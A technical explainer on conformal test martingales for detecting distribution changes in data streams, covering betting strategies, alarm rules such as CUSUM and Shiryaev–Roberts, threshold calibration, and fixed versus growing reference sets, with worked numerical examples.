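Linear bets miss changes that leave the average p-value at one half. Whatever the slope, the bet then multiplies wealth by 1 on average, but wealth tends to fall. Suppose the score is a signed error, such as estimated distance minus true distance in a test where the true distance is known, and the errors become larger in both directions. The p-values then cluster near 0 and 1. A bet with slope 1 multiplies wealth by 0.55 for a p-value of 0.05 and by 1.45 for one of 0.95, so the two together multiply it by 0.80. A slope of −1 gives the same result.

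The opposite change, a loss of spread, causes the same problem. *Conformal Test Martingales*, a tutorial for the Python library crepes, simulates 2,000 scores whose standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.255 at a random time, while their mean moves only from 0 to 0.089. The p-values then gather around the middle of their range. The Simple Jumper never reached 100 with linear bets, but with step bets it reached 100 at observation 875.

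### Step bets, histograms and density estimates

A step bet multiplies the wealth by $b/a$ if the p-value is at most $a$ and by $(1-b)/(1-a)$ if it is larger, which is the best bet when a share $b$ of the p-values falls below $a$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the factor is 0.33 for p-values up to 0.3 and 1.29 for all others, so the wealth grows steadily if the p-values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The crepes library spreads the wealth over 81 step bets, with $a$ and $b$ each ranging over $0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9$.

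Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, studied a case that suits step bets well. Each observation is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 of 10,000 observations. With the observation itself as the score, 40 per cent of the p-values fall below about 0.1 just after the change. The best bet is a step bet that multiplies wealth by 4 for p-values in that range and by 0.67 for the rest. It gains an average of 0.31 in log-wealth per observation, compared with 0.09 for the linear bet with slope −1. A monitor that started with a wealth of 1 at the change would need about 15 observations to reach 100 with the step bet and about 49 with the linear bet.

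In Vovk's simulation, the Simple Jumper's final wealth was below 10¹⁰⁰, while a step bet designed with knowledge of both probabilities and the time of the change had a median final wealth of about 10²⁶⁹. The step in this bet moved gradually as the changed observations joined the ranking and the new 1s became less unusual. No real monitor knows both probabilities and the time of the change, so the second figure measures how much room for improvement the Simple Jumper leaves.

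Step bets are sometimes slower than linear bets to detect a change. In the crepes tutorial, the Simple Jumper with linear bets raised an alarm at observation 7,633 on house sales sorted by date, about a thousand observations earlier than with step bets. On measurements of a chemical property, sorted by the compounds' database numbers, step bets raised the alarm first, at observation 90 instead of 347. With 81 step bets, each starts with a small share of the wealth, so the extra choice helps only if one of them fits the p-values much better than a straight line does.

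A histogram bet learns the shape directly. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal bins, counts the earlier p-values in each, and pays most where the counts are highest. If $N_j$ of the $t - 1$ earlier p-values fell in bin $j$, Ding and colleagues' version pays

$$m \cdot \frac{N_j + 1/2}{t - 1 + m/2}$$

for a new p-value in that bin. With four bins and earlier counts of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the bet pays 2.2 in the first bin and 0.6 in each of the others, which averages 1. The added half keeps every payment above zero. Without it, the first p-value to land in an empty bin would wipe out the wealth permanently.

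The monitor only has to store $m$ counts, and the bet can adapt to a peak anywhere in the interval, but it cannot distinguish p-values within a bin. With ten bins, it treats p-values of 0.001 and 0.09 alike and never multiplies the martingale by more than 10 in one step. More bins would help but take longer to fill. The counts also include the whole history, so if 100 changed p-values follow 900 nominal ones, the histogram has moved only about a tenth of the way to the new shape.

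The plug-in bet of Fedorova and colleagues replaces the histogram with a smooth curve. It puts a small bell-shaped bump at each earlier p-value, adds the bumps and scales the area to 1. Such curves tend to be too low near 0 and 1 because part of each bump falls outside the interval, so Fedorova and colleagues add mirror images of the p-values beyond both ends before drawing the curve. They prove that the plug-in bet's long-run growth rate is at least as high as that of any fixed, continuous and positive bet. The proof assumes that the p-values settle into a stable distribution and that the curve converges to it, so it does not show how quickly the bet reacts to a change.

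Their experiments show when this flexibility helps. On the USPS digits in their original order, the simple mixture ended with a wealth of 2.0 × 10¹⁰ and the plug-in bet with 3.9 × 10⁸. The p-values were mostly small, as the power bet assumes, and the plug-in bet lost wealth while learning a shape already built into the mixture. On 6,435 satellite images, the p-values had a second peak where power bets lose wealth. The mixture reached 560 and the plug-in bet 1.8 × 10¹⁷. After the first 1,000 images, the mixture stood at 0.013, so it would have missed the change, while the plug-in bet had reached 3.74 × 10¹⁵.

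A density estimate from only a few p-values can be badly wrong, and betting on it can lose a lot of capital early on. *Conformal Test Martingales*, from the documentation of another Python package, online_cp, describes a cautious start. The bet is 1 everywhere at first, and the weight of the estimated curve rises linearly to 100 per cent over the first 100 observations.

### The Legendre Jumper

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, keeps the accounts and jumps of the Simple Jumper but adds curved bets to detect changes in spread and asymmetry. The curves are shifted Legendre polynomials, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1. The first two are

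$$\tilde P_1(p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \tilde P_2(p) = 6p^2 - 6p + 1.$$

Each polynomial averages 0 over the interval and stays between −1 and 1, so $1 + \varepsilon \tilde P_k(p)$ is a fair bet for any ε from −1 to 1. Hallberg Szabadváry uses five values of ε from −1/2 to 1/2. Degree 1 gives the Simple Jumper's linear bets, degree 2 gives bets on spread, and degree 3 gives bets on skewness, or asymmetry.

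For the p-values 0.05 and 0.95, on which the linear bet lost a fifth of its wealth, the degree-2 bet with ε = 1/2 pays 1.36 each time and gains 84 per cent in total. With ε = −1/2 it pays 1.25 for a p-value of 0.5 and so profits when p-values gather in the middle. Hallberg Szabadváry tested the two degrees on simulated p-values that crowd towards both ends with an average of one half. Wealth fell with degree 1 and grew exponentially with degree 2. (The paper calls the variance of these p-values smaller than that of uniform ones, but it is larger, at 0.156 compared with 0.083.)

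A degree-2 bet, in turn, gains nothing from a density that is a tilted straight line. Multiplying bets of several degrees together fixes this. With three degrees and five values of ε for each, there are 125 combinations, and each receives only 1/125 of the wealth that the jumps redistribute. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this dilution the "jumping tax". The variational version needs only 15 accounts because it runs a separate jumper for each degree. It takes the wealth-weighted average of ε within each degree and uses the three averages in one combined bet.

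The product of three fair bets on the same p-value is not automatically fair. For degrees 1, 2 and 3 its average is

$$1 + \tfrac{3}{35}\,\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \varepsilon_3,$$

and the algorithm divides by this number. The correction is only about 1 per cent when every ε is 1/2, but it compounds. Without it, a monitor that kept placing this bet would multiply its expected wealth by 100 in about 430 observations of unchanged data.

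Hallberg Szabadváry compared the bets on chemical measurements and quality ratings of 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines. Each jumper took 1,599 wines as initial data and bet on the other 4,898. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the final wealth, so 39.4 means 10³⁹·⁴. The two columns for combined degrees show results for the variational version.

| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 1–2 | Degrees 1–3 |
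|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −14.6 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Original order | 56.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

The combined bets gained most in all three orders that contain a change. The full product, with 125 accounts, did only slightly better than the variational version. Betting on degree 2 or 3 alone did poorly because the change mainly shifted the average p-value. Adding degree 3 to the first two degrees made a clear difference only in the original order.

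Hallberg Szabadváry describes the losses on the shuffled wines as modest, but the wealth of the combined bet with three degrees fell by 19 orders of magnitude and would have to regain all of that before the bet could raise an alarm. Averaging jumpers with five different jump rates prevents most of this loss, because the jumper with $J = 1$ never bets and keeps its fifth of the initial wealth.

The gain in speed is also much smaller than the final wealth suggests. In a separate test with 3,000 runs, red wines followed about 1,100 white ones. At a threshold of 100, the median delay was 86 observations for degree 1 and 83 for degrees 1 and 2 together. At a threshold of one million, the delays were 165 and 141. When a change moves the average, the curved bets therefore speed up detection only slightly at the usual threshold. They are mainly useful for changes that leave the average alone, which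 this dataset hardly tests.

### What the software offers

The crepes library (version 0.9.1) provides linear and step bets, the Simple Jumper, and two "sleeper" algorithms that hold back most of the wealth in case the change comes late. It can also average several algorithms that bet on the same p-values. In the tutorial's simulated example, the average of three algorithms raised an alarm at observation 854, two observations after the fastest of them. Another function ranks each score only among itself and earlier scores, as the guarantee requires.

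Hennhöfer and colleagues' nonconform package (version 1.0.2) offers the power bet, the simple mixture and the Simple Jumper, and can raise alarms on the wealth or on CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics. Its example uses the power bet with κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 100, and ranks every observation against one fixed calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given the past, and they call their own curves from fixed sets illustrative. Copying the example therefore does not automatically guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 1 per cent.

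The online_cp package has the widest choice of betting strategies, with the plug-in bet, the mixture, the sleepers and, from version 0.3.0, the Legendre Jumpers. Its description of the mixture mentions exponential weights for κ, but the code computes the uniform mixture given above.

A monitor written from scratch should store the logarithm of the wealth, as online_cp does. With independent nominal p-values, the power bet with κ = 0.5 typically loses about 18 per cent of its wealth per observation. After roughly three minutes at 20 frames a second, the wealth would fall below the smallest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent. The computer would then round it to zero, and it would stay there regardless of later evidence.

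## Choosing the alarm rule and its threshold

So far, the monitor has raised an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α. This is one of three common rules, and the choice depends on which limit on false alarms the machine needs.

### Two guarantees that exclude each other

The wealth rule limits the probability of false alarm, which is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm when nothing changes. The other option is to require a minimum average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes.

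No rule can have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite average run length. If the probability is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of nominal runs never end in an alarm. Their run length is infinite, so the average is infinite too. A rule with a finite average run length therefore has probability 1 of eventually raising a false alarm.

An infinite average run length makes late changes slower to detect. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend controlling the probability of a false alarm where one would be unacceptably damaging, and the average run length where occasional false alarms are tolerable. Controlling the probability usually suits an emergency shutdown that strands passengers or ruins a production batch. Controlling the average run length usually suits a handover to a human driver, provided that false alarms are rare enough for the driver to keep taking them seriously. A maintenance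 flag that sends a technician to check a camera lens is even less disruptive, so its run length can be shorter.

### Three rules on the same p-values

Let $S_n$ be the wealth after $n$ observations, with $S_0 = 1$, and let $L_n = S_n/S_{n-1}$ be the latest bet's payment, which must never be zero. The wealth rule raises an alarm when $S_n \ge 1/\alpha$. The other two rules use the statistics

$$C_n = \max_{0 \le i < n} \frac{S_n}{S_i}, \qquad \psi_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{S_n}{S_i},$$

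and raise an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold γ. Each ratio is the factor by which wealth has grown since observation $i$. CUSUM, $C_n$, takes the largest ratio, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, $\psi_n$, adds them all up. The monitor can update both without storing past wealth:

$$C_n = L_n \max(C_{n-1}, 1), \qquad \psi_n = L_n(\psi_{n-1} + 1), \qquad C_0 = \psi_0 = 0.$$

When Vovk and colleagues computed the sum directly instead, rounding of the tiny wealth spoiled it shortly before the 200,000th observation.

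The table shows the power bet with κ = 0.5 on ten p-values. The first five are ordinary, and then a change makes most of the last five small.

| Observation | p-value | Factor | Wealth | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.556 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 1.68 |
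| 5 | 0.81 | 0.556 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 2.50 | 6.22 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.38 | 2.50 | 7.22 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 5 | 1.88 | 12.5 | 41.1 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 4.71 | 31.3 | 105 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5 | 23.5 | 156 | 531 |

The last five p-values multiply the wealth by 156 but raise it only to 23.5, because the first five had reduced it to 0.15. Those earlier losses don't affect CUSUM. With a threshold of 100 for all three rules, Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm at observation 9 and CUSUM at observation 10. The wealth rule would need another p-value of 0.01 to raise one.

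However, the same threshold gives very different guarantees under the two rules. A threshold of 100 limits the wealth rule's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. For the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, it guarantees only an average of 100 observations between false alarms, or five seconds of driving at 20 frames a second.

### Why γ bounds the average run length

Imagine that before each observation a new gambler enters a casino with 1 euro, and that everyone inside stakes all their money on the monitor's next bet. A gambler who entered just after observation $i$ has $S_n/S_i$ euros after observation $n$. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the total money held by all the gamblers, and CUSUM is the amount held by the richest one.

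If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the expected total grows only by the euro that each newcomer brings:

$$\mathbb{E}(\psi_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}) = \psi_{n-1} + 1.$$

It follows that $\psi_n - n$ is a martingale. Let $T$ be the first time that $\psi_n$ reaches γ, and stop the game at $T$ or at observation $m$, whichever comes first. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(\min(T, m)) = \mathbb{E}(\psi_{\min(T,m)}) \ge \gamma\, P(T \le m).$$

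As $m$ grows, this becomes $\mathbb{E}(T) \ge \gamma\, P(T < \infty)$. The average run length is therefore at least γ if an alarm is certain to come eventually, and infinite otherwise. The same bound holds for CUSUM because its statistic is the largest of the nonnegative terms that the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up, so at the same threshold CUSUM cannot raise an alarm before the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

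Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended this argument beyond conformal p-values. They define an e-detector as a nonnegative process $M$ such that, when nothing has changed,

$$\mathbb{E}(M_\tau) \le \mathbb{E}(\tau)$$

for every stopping time τ. An alarm at $M_n \ge \gamma$ then has an average run length of at least γ. To build an e-detector, they start a new e-process at each observation and take either the sum or the maximum. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a monitor can average the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics of several bets on the same p-values.

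The casino can also provide the other guarantee if the newcomers bring less money. Suppose the $k$-th gambler brings $w_k$ euros and these amounts sum to at most 1. The expected total then never exceeds 1, so by the argument behind Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Later gamblers must start with very little, so a late change takes longer to detect. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

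The threshold γ can be far too conservative for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a monitor that never bets, so every factor is 1. Its Shiryaev–Roberts statistic equals the number of observations and raises an alarm at observation γ (rounded up), while its CUSUM statistic stays at 1 and never raises one. They recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts rule when an engineer cannot calculate a lower valid threshold for CUSUM.

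### From a threshold to alarms per day

At 20 observations a second, a day has 1,728,000 observations, so the engineer sets γ to that number to average at most one false alarm a day. A program that stores logarithms can use the natural logarithm of γ, which is 14.4. If a fleet of 100 cars runs around the clock and may average at most one false alarm a day in total, γ is 172,800,000 for each car and its logarithm is 19.0.

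This makes the limit for each car 100 times stricter but raises the log-threshold by only 4.6. A bet that gains 0.31 in log-wealth per observation, as the best step bet did just after the change in Vovk's binary example, needs about 15 more observations, or three quarters of a second, to reach the higher threshold.

The time to a false alarm varies widely around its average. Vovk and colleagues ran the Shiryaev–Roberts rule on 100,000 simulated streams of uniform p-values, with γ set to one million. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, more than the target because the statistic usually jumps past the threshold. The median was 0.781 million, and a quarter of the streams produced a false alarm within the first 0.320 million. In the same proportions, a monitor with a target of one false alarm a day would have about a one-in-four chance of producing one within the first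 eight hours.

If an alarm leads to retraining, this spread makes the retraining hard to plan. The spread matters less for maintenance flags, since the monitor can restart after each one. Vovk and colleagues note that when the rule runs repeatedly, the long-run share of observations that trigger a false alarm is at most 1/γ.

### Ruling out early false alarms

An average alone allows much worse than this. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a monitor that ignores the data and raises its alarm at observation 1 or observation 7 with equal probability. Its average run length is 4, but half of its runs raise a false alarm at the first observation.

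His second example is a more realistic detector for a stream of normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It raises an alarm if the first number exceeds 1.28, which has a probability of 10 per cent when nothing has changed, or if any later number exceeds 2.36, which has a probability of 0.9 per cent. Its average run length is 100, the same as for a detector with a constant 1 per cent probability of a false alarm at each observation, so this measure does not distinguish the two. If the mean has already risen by 1 at the start, this detector has a 39 per cent probability of detecting the change at the first observation, compared with 9 per cent for the constant one. But it is slower to detect later changes, with a worst average delay of 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. An engineer might accept this trade-off for a robot that is most likely to have a fault when it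 is switched on.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore requires limits on false alarms by fixed times as well as an average. E-detectors provide such limits automatically. In the casino argument, the expected total when the game stops is at most $m$, so

$$P(T \le m) \le \frac{m}{\gamma}.$$

With γ at 1,728,000, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.07 per cent in the first minute and 4.2 per cent in the first hour. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove the same bound for their restarted e-detectors, in which each new gambler starts with a fresh mixture of bets instead of copying the stakes that the others have learned. The bound is fairly tight for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. In the simulation by Vovk and colleagues, 25 per cent of streams produced a false alarm within 320,000 observations, compared with a bound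 of 32 per cent.

The bound is also useful for missions of limited length. To keep the false-alarm probability at or below 1 per cent during an eight-hour shift of 576,000 observations, γ must be 57.6 million, which has a logarithm of 17.9. If the mission's length is random, $m$ becomes its expected length, provided that the decision to end the mission depends only on the p-values or on unrelated events. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying the bound for all such random lengths is equivalent to setting a threshold on some e-detector.

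### Setting thresholds by simulation

The first systematic study of change detection with inductive conformal martingales, by Volkhonskiy and colleagues, already relied on simulation to compare rules at equal false-alarm rates. "Inductive" means that the monitor scores each observation against a fixed training set, here of 200 observations, so it never has to recompute old scores. It still ranks each new score among all those so far. Ho's earlier attempt had covered only two martingale tests, whereas Volkhonskiy and colleagues compared several scores and betting functions. They used CUSUM in logarithmic form:

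$$c_n = \max\{0,\; c_{n-1} + \log f_n(p_n)\}.$$

They noted that moving from wealth to this statistic loses the theoretical guarantee, and they checked the statistic's behaviour empirically. The lost guarantee is Ville's bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The casino argument still applies, so an alarm at $c_n \ge h$ has an average run length of at least $e^h$.

The test data were normally distributed numbers whose mean rose from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2 after 100 or 200 observations. The table shows the mean delay, in observations, when the change occurs at observation 200 and the probability of an alarm before it is 5 per cent.

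| Detector | What it knows about the data | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical CUSUM | Both distributions exactly | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Conformal, likelihood-ratio score, two-level bet | Normal shape and a rough guess at the new mean | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour score, two-level bet | Only the training sample | 31.3 | 7.1 |
| CUSUM averaged over possible means | Normal shape, but neither mean | 37.8 | 8.0 |
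| Conformal, nearest-neighbour score, averaged power bets | Only the training sample | 244.7 | 19.1 |

With the two-level bet, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 as in the first wealth example, the nearest-neighbour monitor was slightly faster than a CUSUM detector that was told only that the data were normal, but for the smaller change it took five times as long as one that was given both distributions. The choice of bet affected the delay even more than this information did. Averaged power bets multiply wealth by a large factor mainly when p-values are extremely small. A rise of 1 seldom produces such p-values, which probably explains the delay of 245 observations. These results are for one-dimensional data with an early change, so they give little indication of how the methods would perform on camera images.

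Simulation suits conformal monitors particularly well because a computer can generate as many streams of uniform p-values as needed without a model of the data. Vovk and colleagues used simulation to find a lower threshold for CUSUM. With the Simple Jumper's bets, 820 of 100,000 simulated runs (0.82 per cent) reached a threshold of 400,000 within a million observations, and the upper end of a 99.9 per cent confidence interval was 0.92 per cent. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 per cent, the $m/\gamma$ bound requires a threshold of 100 million, which is 250 times as high.

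They also simulated a threshold that rises with time, raising an alarm when CUSUM reaches $4n$ at observation $n$. Its false-alarm probability over the same million observations was about 0.8 per cent. This threshold is below 400,000 for the first 100,000 observations and above it afterwards, so it is better suited to detecting early changes.

Ding and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure with an exact guarantee. The engineer first fixes a horizon, the bets and the tolerated probability α, and then

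1. generates $B$ streams of independent uniform p-values, each as long as the horizon,
2. runs the monitor's bets on every stream and records the highest wealth each one reaches,
3. sorts these maxima and takes number $\lceil (1-\alpha)(B+1) \rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold,
4. raises an alarm on the real stream if its wealth exceeds that threshold.

With 999 simulated streams and an α of 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-highest maximum. If nothing has changed, the real stream's maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1 per cent. This is the same ranking argument as for a single conformal p-value, applied to whole runs. With fewer than 99 simulated streams, the procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so it can never raise an alarm.

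The 1 per cent risk is an average over the random simulations, so any particular threshold may have a slightly higher or lower risk. More simulations reduce this error. Vovk and colleagues instead left a margin by rounding their simulated 1 per cent threshold for CUSUM up from about 348,000 to 400,000, so that the whole confidence interval for the risk lay below 1 per cent.

Simulating the threshold instead of using 1/α helps most over short horizons. In a robot task of 12 observations, the two-level bet reaches a wealth of 100 only if all twelve p-values are below one half. This has a probability of 0.02 per cent, well below the permitted 1 per cent. A threshold of 25 has a false-alarm probability of 0.78 per cent, and eight low p-values in a row are enough to reach it. Over long horizons, wealth has more chances to reach a high value, so the simulated threshold is closer to 1/α. Even halving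 the threshold from 100 to 50 brings the alarm forward by only about two observations if log wealth grows by 0.31 per observation.

The guarantee ends at the horizon. If an engineer calibrates for one hour and lets the monitor run for two, the second hour has no protection, whereas the threshold 1/α would still be valid. The simulated threshold is also invalid if

- nominal frames are correlated, so that their p-values are not independent,
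- the monitor ranks observations against a fixed reference set,
- the bets use the raw data as well as earlier p-values,
- the engineer changes the bets after the simulation.

Thresholds that an engineer tunes by search on recorded drives have no such guarantee in the first place.

### Why the stopping rule may use only the p-values

When nothing has changed, the next p-value is uniform given the earlier p-values, but not necessarily given the earlier scores. Suppose scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the first is 0.9. The second score will probably be lower, in which case its p-value is above one half. Someone who sees only the first p-value cannot predict this, because the first observation has nothing to be ranked against and its p-value is purely random.

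Suppose the monitor's second bet pays 2 if the p-value is above one half and nothing otherwise. An engineer looks at the first score, stops with a wealth of 1 if it is below 0.5, and otherwise lets the monitor place the bet. When the monitor does bet, it wins with an average probability of 0.75, so the expected wealth is 1.5. The overall expected wealth is therefore 1.25, although the data distribution has not changed. The bet was fair given the p-values alone, but the engineer also used the score. Choe and Ramdas used a run of zeros in the same way to raise the average wealth to 1.39.

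An automatic alarm at a fixed threshold is safe because it depends only on the p-values. An operator may also end a drive early for any reason, since this cannot raise the probability that wealth reaches 100 at some point. But if someone uses the video to choose when to read the wealth, its expected value at that moment may exceed 1. The $m/\gamma$ bound can also fail if the raw images determine when the mission ends. Using raw scores to decide when to bet is worse. In the example, the wealth of a monitor that bets only after a high first score is no longer a martingale, so even the fixed threshold loses its guarantee.

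Hiding the raw values from the bettor makes it possible for wealth to grow after a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a monitor whose bets remain fair for somebody who sees all the raw data would be useless if it had to work for every possible nominal distribution. Its bets would have to be fair even if the data had followed a mixture of the old and new distributions from the start, and such a mixture could have produced the same history. The bets would therefore have to be fair under the new distribution too, so wealth would not be expected to grow after the change. With a threshold of 1/α, the monitor would detect a change at any given time with a probability of at most α, no better than its false-alarm rate.

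The result applies to martingales and supermartingales, which never increase on average. Shin and colleagues point out that more general e-processes can allow stopping rules based on the raw data, at least when each observation falls into one of a finite number of categories.

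## Choosing the reference data: a growing set or a fixed one

The guarantees for all three alarm rules assume that the monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far. The comparison set usually starts with nominal scores from earlier drives, and every new score joins it, including those that arrive after a change. As post-change scores accumulate, similar scores gradually stop ranking as unusual. Keeping the nominal scores as a fixed reference set avoids this, but the same sampling error in that set then affects every rank.

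### How a growing set absorbs a change

Suppose the set holds $N$ nominal scores when a change raises the average p-value from 0.5 to $0.5 + d$. (The p-values here give the share of scores at or below the new one, so high scores have p-values near 1.) After $m$ more observations, the monitor compares each new score with $N$ nominal scores and $m$ changed ones. The new score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the changed ones, so the average p-value is about

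$$0.5 + d\,\frac{N}{N+m}.$$

Shaer and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 reference scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The stream began with 300 more scores from the same distribution, followed by 2,000 with mean 1. The p-values jumped after step 300 with both kinds of set. They stayed high to the end with the fixed set but drifted back towards 0.5 with the growing one. For these distributions $d$ is 0.26, so the average p-value rises to 0.76. With the growing set, the formula gives an average of 0.63 after 400 changed observations and 0.54 after 2,000.

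This fading limits the total evidence. For a small change, the best linear bet at first gains about $6d^2$ in log-wealth per observation. With a growing set, the gains shrink and total at most about $6d^2N$, however long the monitor runs. If $d$ is 0.05 and there are $N = 100$ nominal scores, the limit is 1.5, so the wealth can grow by a factor of only about 4.5. With 1,000 nominal scores the limit is 15, which is more than enough.

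Early changes are therefore the hardest to detect with a growing set. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a change that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent. When no nominal data came before the change, the wealth did not grow, because the changed observations were exchangeable with one another. Even after 100 nominal observations, the test detected the change in only a small fraction of 50 runs. They also warn that wealth can fall once the changed data have become the "new normal". Someone who checks the wealth long after a change may therefore find little sign of it.

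### Why a fixed set causes false alarms

Take four reference scores, which divide the number line into five gaps. The first nominal observation is equally likely to land in any of them. Suppose it lands above all four scores. This suggests that the four happen to be low, so the next observation is more likely to land there too, with a probability of 2/6 instead of 1/5. Kuang and Xia prove the general rule. With $n$ reference scores, if $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ nominal observations fell in gap $j$, the next one falls there with probability

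$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}.$$

Each p-value is still uniform when averaged over all the reference sets an engineer might have collected, but the monitor uses only one, which makes the p-values dependent on each other. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) showed that this dependence invalidates Fisher's test, a classical way to combine many p-values into one.

For a given set of $n$ reference scores, the average nominal p-value typically differs from 0.5 by about $1/\sqrt{12n}$, or 0.029 for 100 scores. A monitor that bets on this bias with the best slope gains about $1/(2n)$ in log-wealth per observation, averaged over reference sets. At 20 independent observations a second, its wealth would grow from 1 to 100 in about 46 seconds with 100 reference scores, and in about 16 minutes with the braking car's 2,040. Having to learn the slope delays the false alarm but does not prevent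 it.

Shaer and colleagues measured the effect by running such a monitor on unchanged data 100 times for each reference set size, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. The false-alarm rate was highest with small sets, but it exceeded 5 per cent even with large ones.

### A bet that pays for the error

Shaer and colleagues keep the fixed set and charge each bet for the largest error the set is likely to have. They call the result a conditional conformal test martingale. The monitor works as follows:

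1. It computes the empirical distribution function $\hat F_0(x)$, which is the share of reference scores at or below $x$. The p-value of a new score $X_t$ is $\hat p_t = \hat F_0(X_t)$.
2. It puts a confidence band around this function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true distribution function lies within ε of $\hat F_0$ everywhere, where
$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$
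3. It multiplies its wealth by
$$1 + c\,\bigl(\eta(\hat p_t - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\varepsilon\bigr), \qquad c = \frac{1}{0.5 + \varepsilon}.$$
4. It updates the slope η from the p-values so far and raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α.

The formula for ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for any distribution. If the true distribution function were known, the average nominal p-value would be exactly 0.5. When the band holds, $\hat p_t$ differs from the p-value given by the true distribution function by at most ε, so its average lies between $0.5-\varepsilon$ and $0.5+\varepsilon$. A bet of size $|\eta|$ can then gain at most $|\eta|\varepsilon$ on average from the reference set's error, and the penalty $|\eta|\varepsilon$ offsets this gain. Expected wealth therefore never rises while the data are nominal, so Ville's inequality applies.

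With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.039. A bet with η = 0.5 then multiplies wealth by 1.34 for a p-value of 0.9, but by 0.99 for a p-value of 0.53, which is too close to 0.5 for the gain to offset the penalty. With only 100 scores, ε is 0.122, and the same bet multiplies wealth by 1.22 for a p-value of 0.9 and reduces it even for a p-value of 0.6.

The table shows how the band narrows. Its last column gives the smallest rise in the mean score, in standard deviations, at which the penalised monitor gains wealth on average, assuming normally distributed scores.

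| Reference scores | Typical error of the average p-value | Half-width ε (δ = 0.1) | Smallest useful rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.122 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.07 |

Halving the band's width requires four times as much data. The delay also depends on how far the change exceeds the band. If the average p-value after the change differs from 0.5 by ε + Δ, the expected delay grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, so a change that barely exceeds the band can still take thousands of observations to detect.

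The monitor learns the slope η with the online Newton step, which moves η after each observation in the direction that would have earned more and takes smaller steps as observations accumulate. While the data are nominal, η fluctuates around zero and the resulting small bets lose money. Shaer and colleagues therefore set η to zero whenever its absolute value is below 0.1. In their tests, removing this rule reduced the monitor's power. Raising the threshold to 0.2 also reduced power because it delayed the first bets after a change.

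### Choosing δ and the size of the set

The threshold 1/α limits false alarms only if the band holds. If it fails, which has a probability of at most δ, a false alarm may be certain. The overall probability is therefore at most

$$\alpha(1-\delta) + \delta.$$

Shaer and colleagues used α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 in their synthetic tests, which gives a bound of 14.5 per cent. While δ is 0.1, no choice of α can bring the bound down to 5 per cent. An engineer who wants 5 per cent overall can set δ to 0.025 and α to 0.0256, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 39. With 1,000 reference scores, these settings also increase the half-width from 0.039 to 0.047.

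For 1 per cent overall, δ = 0.005 and a threshold of 199 are enough. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.005 at the same half-width takes exactly twice as many reference scores, because ln 400 is twice ln 20. That is a fairly small increase for a much smaller δ, so there is little reason to leave it at 0.1. The engineer can fix δ first, then estimate from simulated or recorded changes how far the average p-value would move, and collect enough scores to make ε much smaller than that.

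If 100 cars in a fleet share one reference set and the set is bad, all 100 can raise false alarms, whereas the risk α applies to each car's own stream. If each car had its own set, a bad set would affect only that car, but the fleet would need 100 times as much nominal data.

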